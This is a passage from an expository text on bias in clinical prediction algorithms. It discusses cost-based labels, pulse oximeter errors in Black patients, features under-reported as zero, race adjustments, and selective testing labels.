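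Some evidence supports the worry. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94, and so fewer routine chances to be diagnosed. *Accounting for bias in medical data* (Smith, 2024) reports University of Michigan research which found that Black patients are less likely to be tested for severe disease, so some sick patients look healthy in the data.

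However, this error would cause the audit to understate its main finding. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap at the 97th percentile would be larger than 26.3%. The finding would be false only if Black patients collected more codes than equally ill white patients. That is conceivable, because they had nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35 a year against 0.19) and more hospital stays, and clinicians can record a diagnosis at each one.

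Measurements of the body help to settle this, because they do not depend on diagnosis codes. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same scores on five markers:

- systolic blood pressure;
- HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months;
- creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail;
- LDL, or "bad", cholesterol;
- haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, which is low in anaemia.

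Black patients were worse off on all five measures. Their systolic pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers used results from clinical trials and long-term studies to calculate that differences of this size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. They also ruled out a large effect of the programme itself on these measurements. Such an effect would have made the measurements useless for judging the score.

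It is hard to see how extra diagnosis codes could produce higher blood pressure and blood sugar, so an inflated count is an unlikely explanation. The markers are less informative about patients who were not tested. A patient can have an HbA1c result without a diagnosis, but a doctor must order the test, and the comparison leaves out patients without a result. This selection could even exaggerate the gap. If doctors ordered the test for Black patients only when they seemed very ill, the average among those tested would be too high. Blood pressure is less open to this problem because staff measure it at most visits without a special order, though it too requires a visit.

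The laboratory values therefore support the claim that the score underestimated Black patients' illness. They do not show that a count of diagnoses is a good training label, because the count omits undiagnosed disease. The 84% reduction has the same limitation because the manufacturer measured it using recorded health conditions.

### Treating every measure of health as imperfect

If each available measure is flawed, a developer could combine several instead of choosing one. In *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021) tried this with a latent variable model, which social scientists use for things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or political attitudes.

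Boeschoten and colleagues worked with the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Because the hospital's real records are confidential, the release consists of artificial patient records, which software generated to resemble the real ones statistically. The results of Boeschoten and colleagues therefore depend on how faithfully the software preserved the relationships between many variables at once.

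The model treats true health, H, as a hidden quantity that influences eight recorded measures: the five markers, the number of chronic conditions, total cost and avoidable cost. Each measure M<sub>j</sub> is a linear function of health plus an error:

M<sub>j</sub> = a<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>j</sub>H + e<sub>j</sub>

Health in turn depends on race and the previous year's records. The model can separate health from error only by assuming that the errors are unrelated to one another. If two measures tend to move together, the model attributes this entirely to health.

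In its simplest form, the model also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same true health have the same distribution of each measure regardless of group: P(M<sub>j</sub> | H, G) = P(M<sub>j</sub> | H). Cost violates this assumption if equally ill Black and white patients generate different bills. Statisticians call this violation differential item functioning and can estimate its size by adding a group term to the equation for the suspect measure.

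Boeschoten and colleagues built an imitation of the commercial score, whose ranking of patients correlated at 0.82 with the original. They then built two alternatives. The first still predicted cost, but they included race when fitting the model so that the other predictors would not absorb racial differences. When scoring patients, they entered everyone as Black, so patients whose records differed only in race received the same score. The second used the same procedure to predict latent health instead of cost.

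White patients had 0.96 fewer chronic conditions than Black patients with the same imitation score. Correcting the cost prediction for race reduced the gap to 0.58. With the latent health score, the gap was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Adjusting for race was not enough to make cost a suitable label, which agrees with the results of the original label experiment.

The near-zero gap is less impressive than it looks, because Boeschoten and colleagues calculated it using the count of chronic conditions, one of the eight measures they used to estimate latent health. They also did not compare their score with a model trained on that count alone, so the experiment does not show that eight imperfect measures work better than one well-chosen measure.

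Cost failed their test of measurement invariance, with white patients costing an estimated 21.9% more than Black patients at the same level of latent health. The number of chronic conditions also failed, with an estimated difference of 0.453. The article's text treats positive estimates as higher values for white patients, but a note to the table implies the reverse. Only the reading in the text fits the lower costs and worse blood tests of Black patients. On that reading, Black patients had fewer recorded conditions than white patients in the same latent health, which would be expected if doctors had left more of Black patients' illness undiagnosed.

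That is suggestive but weak evidence. Boeschoten and colleagues tested one measure at a time while assuming that the others were invariant, so their estimate for chronic conditions assumes that cost is a fair measure, which their test of cost had just rejected. The assumption that the measures' errors are unrelated is also doubtful, because one visit to a doctor can add both a bill and a diagnosis to the record. If poor access to care lowered all the measures for Black patients together, the model would overestimate their health. Combining measures protects against errors specific to one of them, but detecting a shared error requires a measurement that does not depend on access to care.

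### Which patients the score underestimated

A gap between Black and white patients can arise if the score underestimates everyone with a certain kind of illness and Black patients have that illness more often. It can also arise if the score underestimates Black patients more than otherwise similar white patients. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that distinguishes these two causes and applies it to the same synthetic data, which contain 48,784 patient-years, 11% of them for Black patients.

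Modenesi and colleagues first converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, using a curve that kept patients in the same order. This was their own interpretation of the score, and no hospital had used it that way. They then divided patients into "pockets" of people whose records from the previous year predicted illness in similar ways. They trained a random forest, a collection of many decision trees, to predict the number of conditions without using race or sex. They treated two patients as similar if many of the trees sorted them into the same final branch. They formed the pockets with one part of the data and measured the score's errors in another, so that they would not mistake chance patterns in the first part for findings.

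Across all patients, the converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed, but it was wrong in all five subgroups. It predicted 0.78 conditions too few for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who accounted for a third of the patient-years. In the four healthier subgroups it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average. A second way of grouping patients revealed a larger error among the 3% with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, for whom the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the records showed 7.7.

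Both explanations for the racial gap applied. The score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. The high blood pressure pocket contained 49% of Black patients' patient-years, compared with 33% of white patients'. Within that pocket, the score still underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients', and the audit also detected gaps in two of the other four pockets.

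The published figures allow a rough split of the 0.65 gap. The score's average error was about 1.2 conditions lower in the high blood pressure pocket than elsewhere, and Black patients were 16 percentage points more likely to be in that pocket. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.2, so less than a third of the gap comes from Black patients' concentration in that pocket, and most of it comes from differences within pockets. But with only five pockets, patients in the same pocket can still differ a lot, and some of the remaining gap may arise because Black patients are sicker than their pocket's average.

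A developer could reduce the first part of the gap by correcting predictions for all very ill patients, without considering race, but the second part would remain. Changing the label reduced both in this case. Modenesi and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or chronic conditions. The model trained on conditions had no detectable racial gap in any pocket, and an overall gap of only 0.13. The model trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a disparity that an audit of race alone would miss. The same disparity was much smaller in the commercial score, at 0.11.

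In the audit, the score's largest overestimate was for patients who had no routine laboratory tests but fairly high earlier costs. It predicted 0.92 conditions for them, but their records showed 0.20. These patients may have been healthy and the score wrong. But doctors are also most likely to overlook diabetes or kidney disease in people without laboratory tests, so some of the apparent overestimate may be undiagnosed illness. The audit cannot settle this because it relied on recorded conditions, so the doubts about diagnosis counts persist.

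### Industry practice since 2019

At the end of their article, Obermeyer and colleagues described an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to develop better labels. They hoped the company would include these in a future version of the algorithm and that other companies would follow. A successful experiment in 2019 does not show that either happened, and there is little public evidence about which labels vendors now use. In June 2026, the health policy organisation KFF released a podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, in which Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come. Certification is a poor guide to this progress, because vendors and hospitals can choose whether to seek it. *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy* (Duff-Brown, 2026) summarises a discussion with the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello in which voluntary certification of health AI is linked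 to uneven oversight.

The study covers one algorithm at one hospital, so it cannot show how common such errors are or how large they are elsewhere. The $1,801 gap reflects how one set of insured patients used care, and a cost label would do less harm where equally ill people receive equal treatment. The manufacturer's national replication makes it unlikely that the result was peculiar to this hospital, and the industry's reliance on cost gives reason to suspect the same error in similar algorithms, but each would need its own audit. The study also could not test the programme's assumption that the sickest patients gain the most from it. A label based on illness brings the algorithm closer to predicting need, but the patients with the greatest need may not be those who would benefit most.

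The researchers could trace the disparity to its cause because they had inside access. With only the scores and medical records, they could have shown that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but they would have had to guess why. The manufacturer could have found the problem earlier. It reproduced the result with its own national data once someone suggested comparing the scores with illness as well as cost.

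## Comparing devices and records with better measurements

Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests helped show that the cost algorithm underestimated Black patients' illness, because they did not depend on diagnosis codes. But devices make errors too, and many models use their readings as predictors. To find out whether a device is less accurate in one group, researchers need paired measurements: a routine reading and a reference-standard measurement from the same patient at nearly the same time. The difference between the two is the device's error, and researchers can compare its average and spread across groups.

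### Pulse oximeters and arterial blood

A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Hospital staff use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen and how much. The reference standard is an arterial blood gas test, in which a clinician draws blood from an artery and a laboratory instrument measures the saturation directly.

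In 2020, researchers compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial oxygen saturation, using pairs of measurements taken within ten minutes of each other. The records came from the University of Michigan Hospital and from intensive care units at 178 hospitals. The researchers looked for hidden low oxygen (occult hypoxaemia), which they defined as an arterial saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%.

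| | Michigan | 178 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults receiving extra oxygen, January to July 2020 | Intensive care patients, 2014 to 2015 |
| Black and white patients | 276 and 1,333 | 1,050 and 7,342 |
| Pairs of measurements | 10,789 | 37,308 |
| Hidden low oxygen, Black patients | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 160 of 939 (17.0%) |
| Hidden low oxygen, white patients | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

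Hidden low oxygen was about three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation hardly changed them (11.4% for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients).

These percentages are shares of the reassuring readings, not of the patients with low oxygen, so they are not false negative rates and depend partly on how common low oxygen is. If Black patients in these hospitals had low oxygen more often, their percentage would be higher even if the device were equally accurate for both groups. However, the oximeter was also worse at distinguishing low from adequate oxygen in Black patients. In Michigan, a randomly chosen low-oxygen measurement had a lower oximeter reading than a randomly chosen adequate one 84% of the time for Black patients and 89% for white patients. These figures do not depend on how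 common low oxygen is, and they would not change if the device added two points to every reading. The gap therefore suggests that errors were less consistent in Black patients, not just larger.

*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of general wards in the Veterans Health Administration, found that oximeter readings were both more biased and less precise in Black patients. Staff could not solve this by checking a patient's oximeter reading against a blood test once. Even if the two had recently agreed, a later normal reading was fairly reassuring for a white patient but less reassuring for a Black patient.

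### Who gets the reference test

Drawing arterial blood is painful and takes time, so doctors order the test mainly for patients they are worried about. The paired data therefore omit most people who have an oximeter reading. This selective testing could exaggerate the racial gap, as with the blood sugar tests in the cost study.

A short calculation shows how strong this selection would have to be. Among patients with a reassuring reading, let k be the chance that a patient with low oxygen gets the blood test, divided by the chance for a patient with adequate oxygen. Then

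odds of low oxygen among tested patients = k × odds among all such patients.

If k is the same for both groups, testing inflates both rates but leaves the ratio of the odds unchanged. The odds of hidden low oxygen were 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for white patients in Michigan, and 3.1 times as high in the 178 hospitals. A difference in k could explain the whole gap only if k were more than three times as large for Black patients. That seems unlikely, particularly in intensive care, where staff routinely sample arterial blood from many patients. A smaller difference in k could still make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

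Laboratory studies avoid this problem because researchers take both measurements from every volunteer while lowering the oxygen in the air the volunteer breathes. *Data (in)equities in data science* (Rountree, Parikh and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that such studies identified the error almost as soon as oximeters came onto the market. Their healthy volunteers do not have the poor circulation of many hospital patients. The two kinds of study therefore have different weaknesses, but they agree on the direction of the error.

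Hospital records also usually contain race rather than skin colour, which is what affects the device's light. Two people of the same race can have very different skin tones, so a comparison by race probably understates the difference between very light and very dark skin.

### From device error to missed treatment

Rountree and colleagues use the oximeter to show how a measurement error can lead to unequal care. Let W be the true saturation, W* the oximeter reading, and A equal 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin. The reading is

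W* = W + ε

where the error ε depends on skin colour, on clinical factors such as circulation, and on W itself. On average the device reads too high for everyone, but more so for dark skin:

E[ε | A = 1] > E[ε | A = 0] > 0

The error also grows as the true saturation falls, so it is largest when patients most need help.

Suppose that staff give oxygen (Z = 1) whenever the reading is below a cut-off w<sub>0</sub>, which in practice lies between 88% and 94%. Dark-skinned patients whose true saturation is below the cut-off are more likely to have a reading above it, so they are less likely to be treated:

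P(Z = 1 | W < w<sub>0</sub>, A = 1) < P(Z = 1 | W < w<sub>0</sub>, A = 0)

This violates equality of opportunity, which requires that people who need an intervention have the same chance of getting it in every group. The requirement is the same as equal true positive rates, except that it considers who gets treated rather than who a model flags.

Finally, missed treatment leads to worse outcomes. If oxygen reduces the risk of a bad outcome by the same amount τ for everyone, and nothing else differs between the groups, the extra risk for dark-skinned patients is

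τ × [P(Z = 1 | A = 0) − P(Z = 1 | A = 1)]

This last step is the weakest because oxygen mainly helps people with low oxygen levels. Two groups could have the same overall treatment rate even if one had far more untreated patients who needed oxygen.

Rountree and colleagues simulated patients using the 2020 hospital data as a guide. They included both device error and a separate bias that made staff less willing to treat Black patients than white patients with the same reading. Among simulated patients with low oxygen, 24% of Black patients and 7% of white patients went untreated when treatment strictly followed the oximeter. Rountree and colleagues also give the rates from the 178 hospitals as 18% and 6%, slightly different from the published 17.0% and 6.2%, and describe the cases as "occult or untreated". But the hospital study did not measure missed treatment, and all its Michigan patients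 were already receiving oxygen.

With both biases present, the share of simulated patients who needed a ventilator was as follows.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment based on true saturation | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| Treatment based on the oximeter | 5.9% | 13.4% |

Replacing the true saturation with the oximeter reading raised the rate by five percentage points for Black patients and hardly at all for white patients.

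Rountree and colleagues also switched each bias on and off, but those comparisons are harder to interpret. Their treatment rates imply about nine Black patients with low oxygen for every ten white patients with low oxygen when device error was on, and only about three for every ten when it was off. Switching on the error therefore seems to have made the simulated Black patients sicker, when it should only have changed their readings. Staff did not follow the oximeter strictly in these runs, and device error alone produced a much smaller treatment gap. Staff treated 73.9% of Black patients with low oxygen and 79.5% of white ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

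Evidence on patient outcomes is weaker than evidence on the device. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients than in white patients, with several other groups in between. In most studies, patients with hidden low oxygen fared worse than those without it. But the review found insufficient evidence to conclude firmly whether the resulting harm differs by race.

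### Why an auditor may find no problem

At the simulated rates, among 100 Black and 100 white patients with low oxygen, the oximeter would give low readings for 76 of the Black patients and 93 of the white patients. Suppose staff treat only the patients with low readings. An auditor who takes the readings as true would conclude that everyone who needed oxygen received it, because the auditor would count the 24 untreated Black patients and 7 untreated white patients as not needing it.

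Comparing how staff treat Black and white patients with the same reading does not reveal device error either. Rountree and colleagues propose this comparison as a test for biased decisions by staff. In the simulation with device error alone, it correctly showed no difference by race (p = 0.87), because staff treated equal readings equally. Detecting the device's error requires arterial blood tests for at least some patients.

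A risk model that uses oximeter readings as a predictor is easier to audit if its label comes from another source. An audit that uses death as the label can still show that the model misses more Black patients, whereas one that uses oximeter readings below 88% would leave out many of those cases.

Oximeter errors can also affect a diagnosis that developers might use as a label. Sleep clinics often use oximeters to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports research from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, that compared oxygen-based scoring with measurements of airflow. Oxygen-based scoring detected about 20% fewer of the airflow-defined events in Black participants than in white ones. One would expect this gap if the oximeter overestimates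 low saturations, since each drop in oxygen would look shallower than it was. However, airflow is not a direct measure of blood oxygen, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in how far oxygen fell.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, proposed stricter testing in January 2025. Its 2013 guidance had recommended studies of at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin. MedTech Dive reports that the new draft raises the recommended minimum to 150, with at least a quarter of participants in each of three skin-tone groups. The FDA recommends that manufacturers assess skin tone both by eye, using the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone Scale, and by calculating an angle from colour measurements.

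Studies need more participants because small ones can easily miss a difference between groups. Rountree and colleagues calculate how many independent measurements a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in average error. If individual errors have a standard deviation of three points, their formula requires about 71 measurements from dark-skinned patients. That assumes a very large comparison group. With two equal groups, each would need about twice as many. Repeated readings from two volunteers are a poor substitute for more participants because readings from the same person tend to share the same error.

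The guidance is still not final in late 2026. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is marked "Not for implementation", and its recommendations would not be legally binding even if finalized. In October 2026, the agency put the final version on its second list of priorities for the coming fiscal year, which is for documents it will publish if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The guidance concerns applications to market oximeters, so it would not correct the readings already in hospital databases, which developers will continue to use to train and audit algorithms.

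### Missing histories stored as zero

An oximeter reading is at least in the record, but other predictors can be missing without any sign. US government agencies, for example, often have medical claims for people on public insurance but not for people with private insurance. If a privately insured patient has been treated for depression, the agency's count of past treatments may be zero, the same as for someone who has never been treated.

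*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies data in which unreported values are recorded as zero. Unlike with values marked as missing, the analyst cannot tell which zeros are real. In the paper's model, a person's outcome is a linear function of their true history Z and other predictors. The recorded history X equals Z with probability m and zero otherwise, and m differs between groups.

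Consider a simplified case with one predictor. Suppose that a person's true risk is 2% plus 5 percentage points for each past treatment. Publicly and privately insured people are equally numerous and have the same true histories, with an average of 2 treatments and a variance of 4. The records omit the histories of 10% of publicly insured people and 50% of privately insured people, or 30% overall. A standard regression on the recorded histories then estimates the effect of each treatment as

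estimated effect = true effect × v / (v + (1 − m)μ²)

where μ is the average number of treatments, v is the variance and m is the overall share recorded. Here that is 5 × 4 / (4 + 0.3 × 4), or about 3.8 points. The estimate is too low because the model has learned from people who seem to have no history but have high risks. The same people raise the starting risk from 2% to 6.6%.

| Person | True risk | Model's score |
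|---|---|---|
| No past treatments | 2% | 6.6% |
| Six treatments, all recorded | 32% | 29.7% |
| Six treatments, none recorded | 32% | 6.6% |

With a threshold of 20%, the model flags 90% of publicly insured people with six treatments but only 50% of equally troubled people with private insurance. If the agency responds to a flag by offering help, privately insured people miss out, but if it responds by opening an investigation, publicly insured people receive more than their share of scrutiny.

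With several predictors, the model relies less on the incomplete one and more on others correlated with it. Akpinar and colleagues proved that, at high thresholds, this can make selection rates too high or too low. The group with more missing histories is usually flagged too rarely, because without those histories its scores vary less and fewer are extreme. The opposite can happen if two predictors that each raise the score tend not to occur together, such as visits to a paediatrician and visits to a doctor for adults.

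To see which result is more common, the researchers deleted values from public datasets on income and criminal justice, one predictor and one group at a time. When they deleted values of important predictors, such as hours worked or earlier convictions, the model flagged the affected group less often, and the effect generally grew as they deleted more.

They also tested a model that used birth records from an American county to predict whether child protective services would remove a newborn from its family within three years. They set the parents' mental and behavioural health data to zero for mothers who were not on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The model then flagged families on Medicaid about 10% more often. It also flagged Black families somewhat more often, because Black mothers were more likely to be on Medicaid. The true effect of missing histories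 could be larger, since the original records probably already lacked some of the privately insured mothers' data.

### Correcting for histories that the records omit

The obvious remedies worked poorly. When Akpinar and colleagues removed the health data from the birth model, the disparity between families on and off Medicaid reversed, and the model flagged more Black families at most of the thresholds they considered. In the criminal justice data, replacing every zero with an estimate made the model flag the group with missing records too often, because most people with no recorded convictions really had none.

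Training only on people with non-zero histories recovered the true effect of each predictor but increased the disparity. The model still received false zeros when it made predictions, and it no longer compensated by relying on other predictors. A developer therefore has to correct both the training and the predictions.

Akpinar and colleagues propose a correction for each stage. In training, they change the loss, the measure of error that the model tries to minimise. For each person, they calculate the loss with the recorded history and the loss with that history set to zero, and combine them:

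corrected loss = (1/m) × loss with recorded history − ((1 − m)/m) × loss with history set to zero

Its average over which histories happen to be missing equals the loss on the true histories. When making predictions, they replace each zero with the average true history of people in the same group whose records show zero.

In the insurance example, suppose that 20% of people in both groups have truly had no treatment. People with a recorded zero have then had an average of 0.7 treatments if publicly insured and 1.7 if privately insured. Corrected scores based on the true effects are 5.6% and 10.3%, respectively. These are right on average, but a privately insured person with six unrecorded treatments gets 10.3% instead of 32% and remains below the threshold. Only other predictors, or the missing history, could distinguish that person from someone who has never needed treatment.

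On the criminal justice data, the two corrections together reduced the disparity considerably with no visible loss of accuracy. But Akpinar and colleagues artificially deleted the histories and generated outcomes from a linear formula, so the corrections may work less well on real records. The method also requires a value for m, which an analyst might estimate from private insurance claims, or from the records alone by assuming that histories go missing at random within each group. The second option is risky, as the conflicting estimates of undetected reoffending showed for labels.

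### Using race to compensate for poor data

Corrections of this kind require knowing a person's group. When the groups are racial, this raises an older dispute about whether clinical tools should use race at all.

Many cancer risk tools use family history as a predictor, but records of it are limited to what patients know and staff write down. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, a study of 522,105 primary care patients, found that the availability and completeness of this information differed by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language. A tool that relies on these records will miss some patients with a family history of cancer.

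Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, examined a model for colorectal cancer in which reported family history was less reliable for Black participants. Adding race as a predictor made the model more accurate and increased the share of Black participants in the group it classified as high-risk. They argue that a race term can compensate when the quality of predictors differs by race, as it often does in clinical data.

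Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 people in each group have a family history of the cancer and an 8% risk of developing it, while everyone else has a 2% risk. White patients report 90 of the 100 histories and Black patients report 50. Among people who report no family history, the risk is 2.07% for white patients and 2.32% for Black patients, because more of the Black patients have an unrecorded history. A model without race predicts a risk of about 2.2% for all of them. A model with race predicts the right average for each group, although the 50 Black patients with unreported histories still get scores far below their true risk of 8%.

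The correction in this example is small because most people without a reported history really have none. A race term also captures every other difference in risk between the groups. If Black patients have higher rates of the cancer for other reasons, the term will raise their scores for those reasons too. Auditors then cannot tell how much of the change in who counts as high-risk came from poorly recorded family histories.

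The case against race terms draws heavily on the history of kidney tests. Laboratories estimate kidney function from blood creatinine, and a higher level suggests worse function. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, describes how the calculation raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, based on the conjecture that they had more muscle and therefore more creatinine. The adjustment made their kidneys appear healthier, which delayed diagnosis and access to transplants. This race term was also meant to correct for a proxy that supposedly behaved differently in Black patients, so a plausible explanation about measurement is not enough to justify a race term.

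The kidney adjustment made Black patients look healthier and reduced their access to care, while the colorectal adjustment makes more of them eligible for attention. Zink and colleagues attribute the problem to the data, whereas the kidney adjustment rested on a claim about Black people's bodies. But both are open to the objection that a race term gives everyone in a group the same correction. A Black patient who knows her family's medical history in detail gets the colorectal adjustment meant for people who do not. That adjustment also becomes outdated if a clinic starts taking better histories.

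As of late 2026, there is still no consensus on whether risk prediction models should include race. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* described the same disagreement in 2023. Some institutions had removed race from existing tools because they feared that including it would turn a social category into a biological one. Developers worried that removing it would make predictions less accurate for everyone and put minority patients at a particular disadvantage. The finding by Zink and colleagues is a good reason to test a model with and without race before removing race from it, but not a reason to include race in every model.

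Where possible, collecting better data is preferable to either choice. A clinic can ask patients whether they know their relatives' medical histories, and an oximeter manufacturer can measure skin tone directly. Both target the cause of the error without treating everyone of the same race alike.

A race term also requires a reliable label. In the colorectal example, the term raises Black patients' scores only because the records include the additional cancers. If doctors missed enough of those cancers, adding race could lower Black patients' scores instead.

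## Patients who were never tested but are recorded as healthy

Doctors miss some cases of a disease because they never order the test for it. Many datasets record these patients as healthy because developers count anyone without a positive result as not having the disease. For example, common definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rely on blood cultures, so a patient who never had one is recorded as not having sepsis. Developers label untested patients this way because doctors test only a small fraction of patients for many conditions, and a model trained on that fraction alone might not work for everyone else.

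Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that become known only if someone decides to test or treat the patient. Let Y equal 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and let T equal 1 if the patient was tested and 0 otherwise. If tests are accurate, the recorded label is L = T × Y. A label is positive only when a patient has the disease and was tested, so a negative label can mean either that a test ruled out the disease or that the patient was never tested.

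For untested patients, the true outcome is missing, and usually missing not at random (MNAR). Doctors test people who seem ill, judging partly by signs that nobody writes down, such as how much pain a patient is in. Among patients with identical records, those who have the disease are therefore more likely to be tested. Recording untested patients as "negative" hides the fact that their outcomes are missing, just as storing missing histories as zero hides that those are missing.

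### Unequal testing and undertesting

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, analysed the effects of this rule when groups are tested at different rates. They call this disparate censorship; a plainer name is unequal testing. In their causal model, a patient's recorded features X determine the risk of disease, while both X and the group G influence the doctor's decision to test. They assume that X contains every direct cause of the disease and that tests are always right. The model therefore leaves out the unrecorded signs of illness that make real outcomes MNAR.

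Chang and colleagues distinguish unequal testing from undertesting, which means testing one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Group 2 is undertested relative to group 1 if, at some risk r,

P(T = 1 | risk = r, G = 2) < P(T = 1 | risk = r, G = 1)

Two groups can have the same overall testing rate even though doctors undertest one of them, as in this invented example.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
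|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients tested | 200 of 200 | 300 of 400 |
| Low-risk patients tested | 200 of 800 | 100 of 600 |
| All patients tested | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |

Doctors may reasonably test a group less often because its members have a lower risk. Less frequent testing makes the labels wrong only if some of the untested patients are ill.

### When undertesting makes a model worse for one group

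A model trained on labels that record untested patients as healthy will not necessarily perform worse for the undertested group. Chang and colleagues compared the model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, within each group. They also compared how well the model ranked cases in one group against non-cases in the other.

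If the groups have the same distribution of features, and the same features imply the same risk in both, the model predicts true outcomes equally well for both, even if doctors severely undertest one of them. The features don't distinguish the groups, so any harm from the missing labels affects both equally. An auditor who used the recorded labels could still find a gap, because fewer of the undertested group's cases would be recorded.

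*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with medical images. Models were trained on data in which 25% of one group's positive cases had been relabelled as negative, then tested on correct labels. Accuracy fell significantly only in datasets where a model could easily identify a patient's group from the images. In the others, the group with altered labels benefited from what the model had learned from the other group's correct labels.

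When the groups differ in their features, the effect depends on which group doctors undertest. Suppose that patients with a risk score above 5 are ill, and that doctors test everyone above 5 in the low-risk group but only those above 7 in the high-risk group. Between 5 and 7, almost all the recorded cases come from the low-risk group, but the high-risk group makes up more of the patients as the score rises, so the share with a positive label falls. The model learns to rank sicker patients below less sick ones. If doctors undertest the low-risk group instead, the share with a positive label rises with the score, and the model still ranks sicker patients higher.

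Patients with the same features can also have different risks if they belong to different groups. Heart attacks, for instance, can produce different symptoms in women and men. Chang and colleagues proved that a model can still rank patients correctly in both groups if, within each group, doctors give symptoms the same relative weight as the disease does. Doctors can set the threshold for testing too high, as long as they rank patients correctly. A doctor who looks for men's typical symptoms in women violates this condition.

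The proofs for groups that differ require strong assumptions, including that the recorded features perfectly separate ill patients from healthy ones and that doctors test everyone above a fixed threshold, plus a few others at random.

### Simulated patients and hospital records

Chang and colleagues checked these results on simulated patients with ten features each. They trained one model on the true outcomes and another on the recorded labels, then evaluated both against the true outcomes. As they raised the testing threshold for the high-risk group from 5 to 7, the gaps between the groups grew. When they did the same for the low-risk group, the difference in AUC never exceeded 0.01, although doctors in the simulation eventually missed nearly all of that group's cases. Gaps also widened as they made the causes of disease in one group less like the symptoms that prompted a test.

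A simulation can show this because the researchers know which untested patients are ill and can change the testing rule while keeping everything else the same, neither of which is possible with hospital records. But it cannot show how real doctors choose whom to test, so Chang and colleagues also examined MIMIC-IV, a public database that many developers use. The data came from a Boston hospital and included 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients.

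Black patients were significantly less likely to get seven of the nine common tests compared, including blood cultures, chest X-rays and arterial blood gases. This is good evidence of unequal testing, but it does not establish undertesting because the comparison did not adjust for risk. The pattern also does not hold for every test and hospital. The intensive care database that El Mir and colleagues cite showed the opposite for blood sugar tests.

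### Blood samples from people whom no doctor chose to test

To learn how many untested people are ill, researchers need a test that everyone received. UK Biobank, a British research project, took blood from all its participants when they joined between 2006 and 2010. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared the blood test results of 186,449 participants with their medical records. The records contained no diagnosis or treatment for 19% of people whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, 32% of those with poor kidney function and 62% of those with anaemia.

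The missing cases were not a random sample. Among people with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 99% of those whose doctors had tested it in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of the rest. This is partly because doctors keep testing people they have already diagnosed.

Unexpectedly, doctors were more likely to record previously unrecorded anaemia in disadvantaged groups. Among people whose anaemia was not yet on record, the share who had it recorded within five years was 11 percentage points higher in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived fifth, and 14 points higher in non-white than in white participants. Differences in severity did not explain these gaps. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the records of disadvantaged groups always miss more cases.

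A single blood result is not a diagnosis, and some values return to normal. When researchers measured participants again a few years later, only 26% of those whose anaemia was still unrecorded remained in the anaemic range. Testing more people would also leave some gaps in the records. Of the participants with poor kidney function whose doctors never recorded kidney disease, 70% had a later abnormal result from their own doctor's practice. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation treats a positive test as a diagnosis, which is clearly too simple for kidney disease.

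Jeong and colleagues also measured how the incomplete labels affect models trained to choose which people without a diagnosis a health service should test. When the service tested the tenth with the highest scores, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal blood results than models trained on the blood results themselves. Waiting for later diagnoses would not give an auditor a reliable label. Among the anaemia models built with gradient boosting, a common method, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who were already anaemic.

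### Training and auditing on tested patients only

The simplest remedy is to drop untested patients. This works for training if the recorded features account for everything that affects both testing and illness, so that

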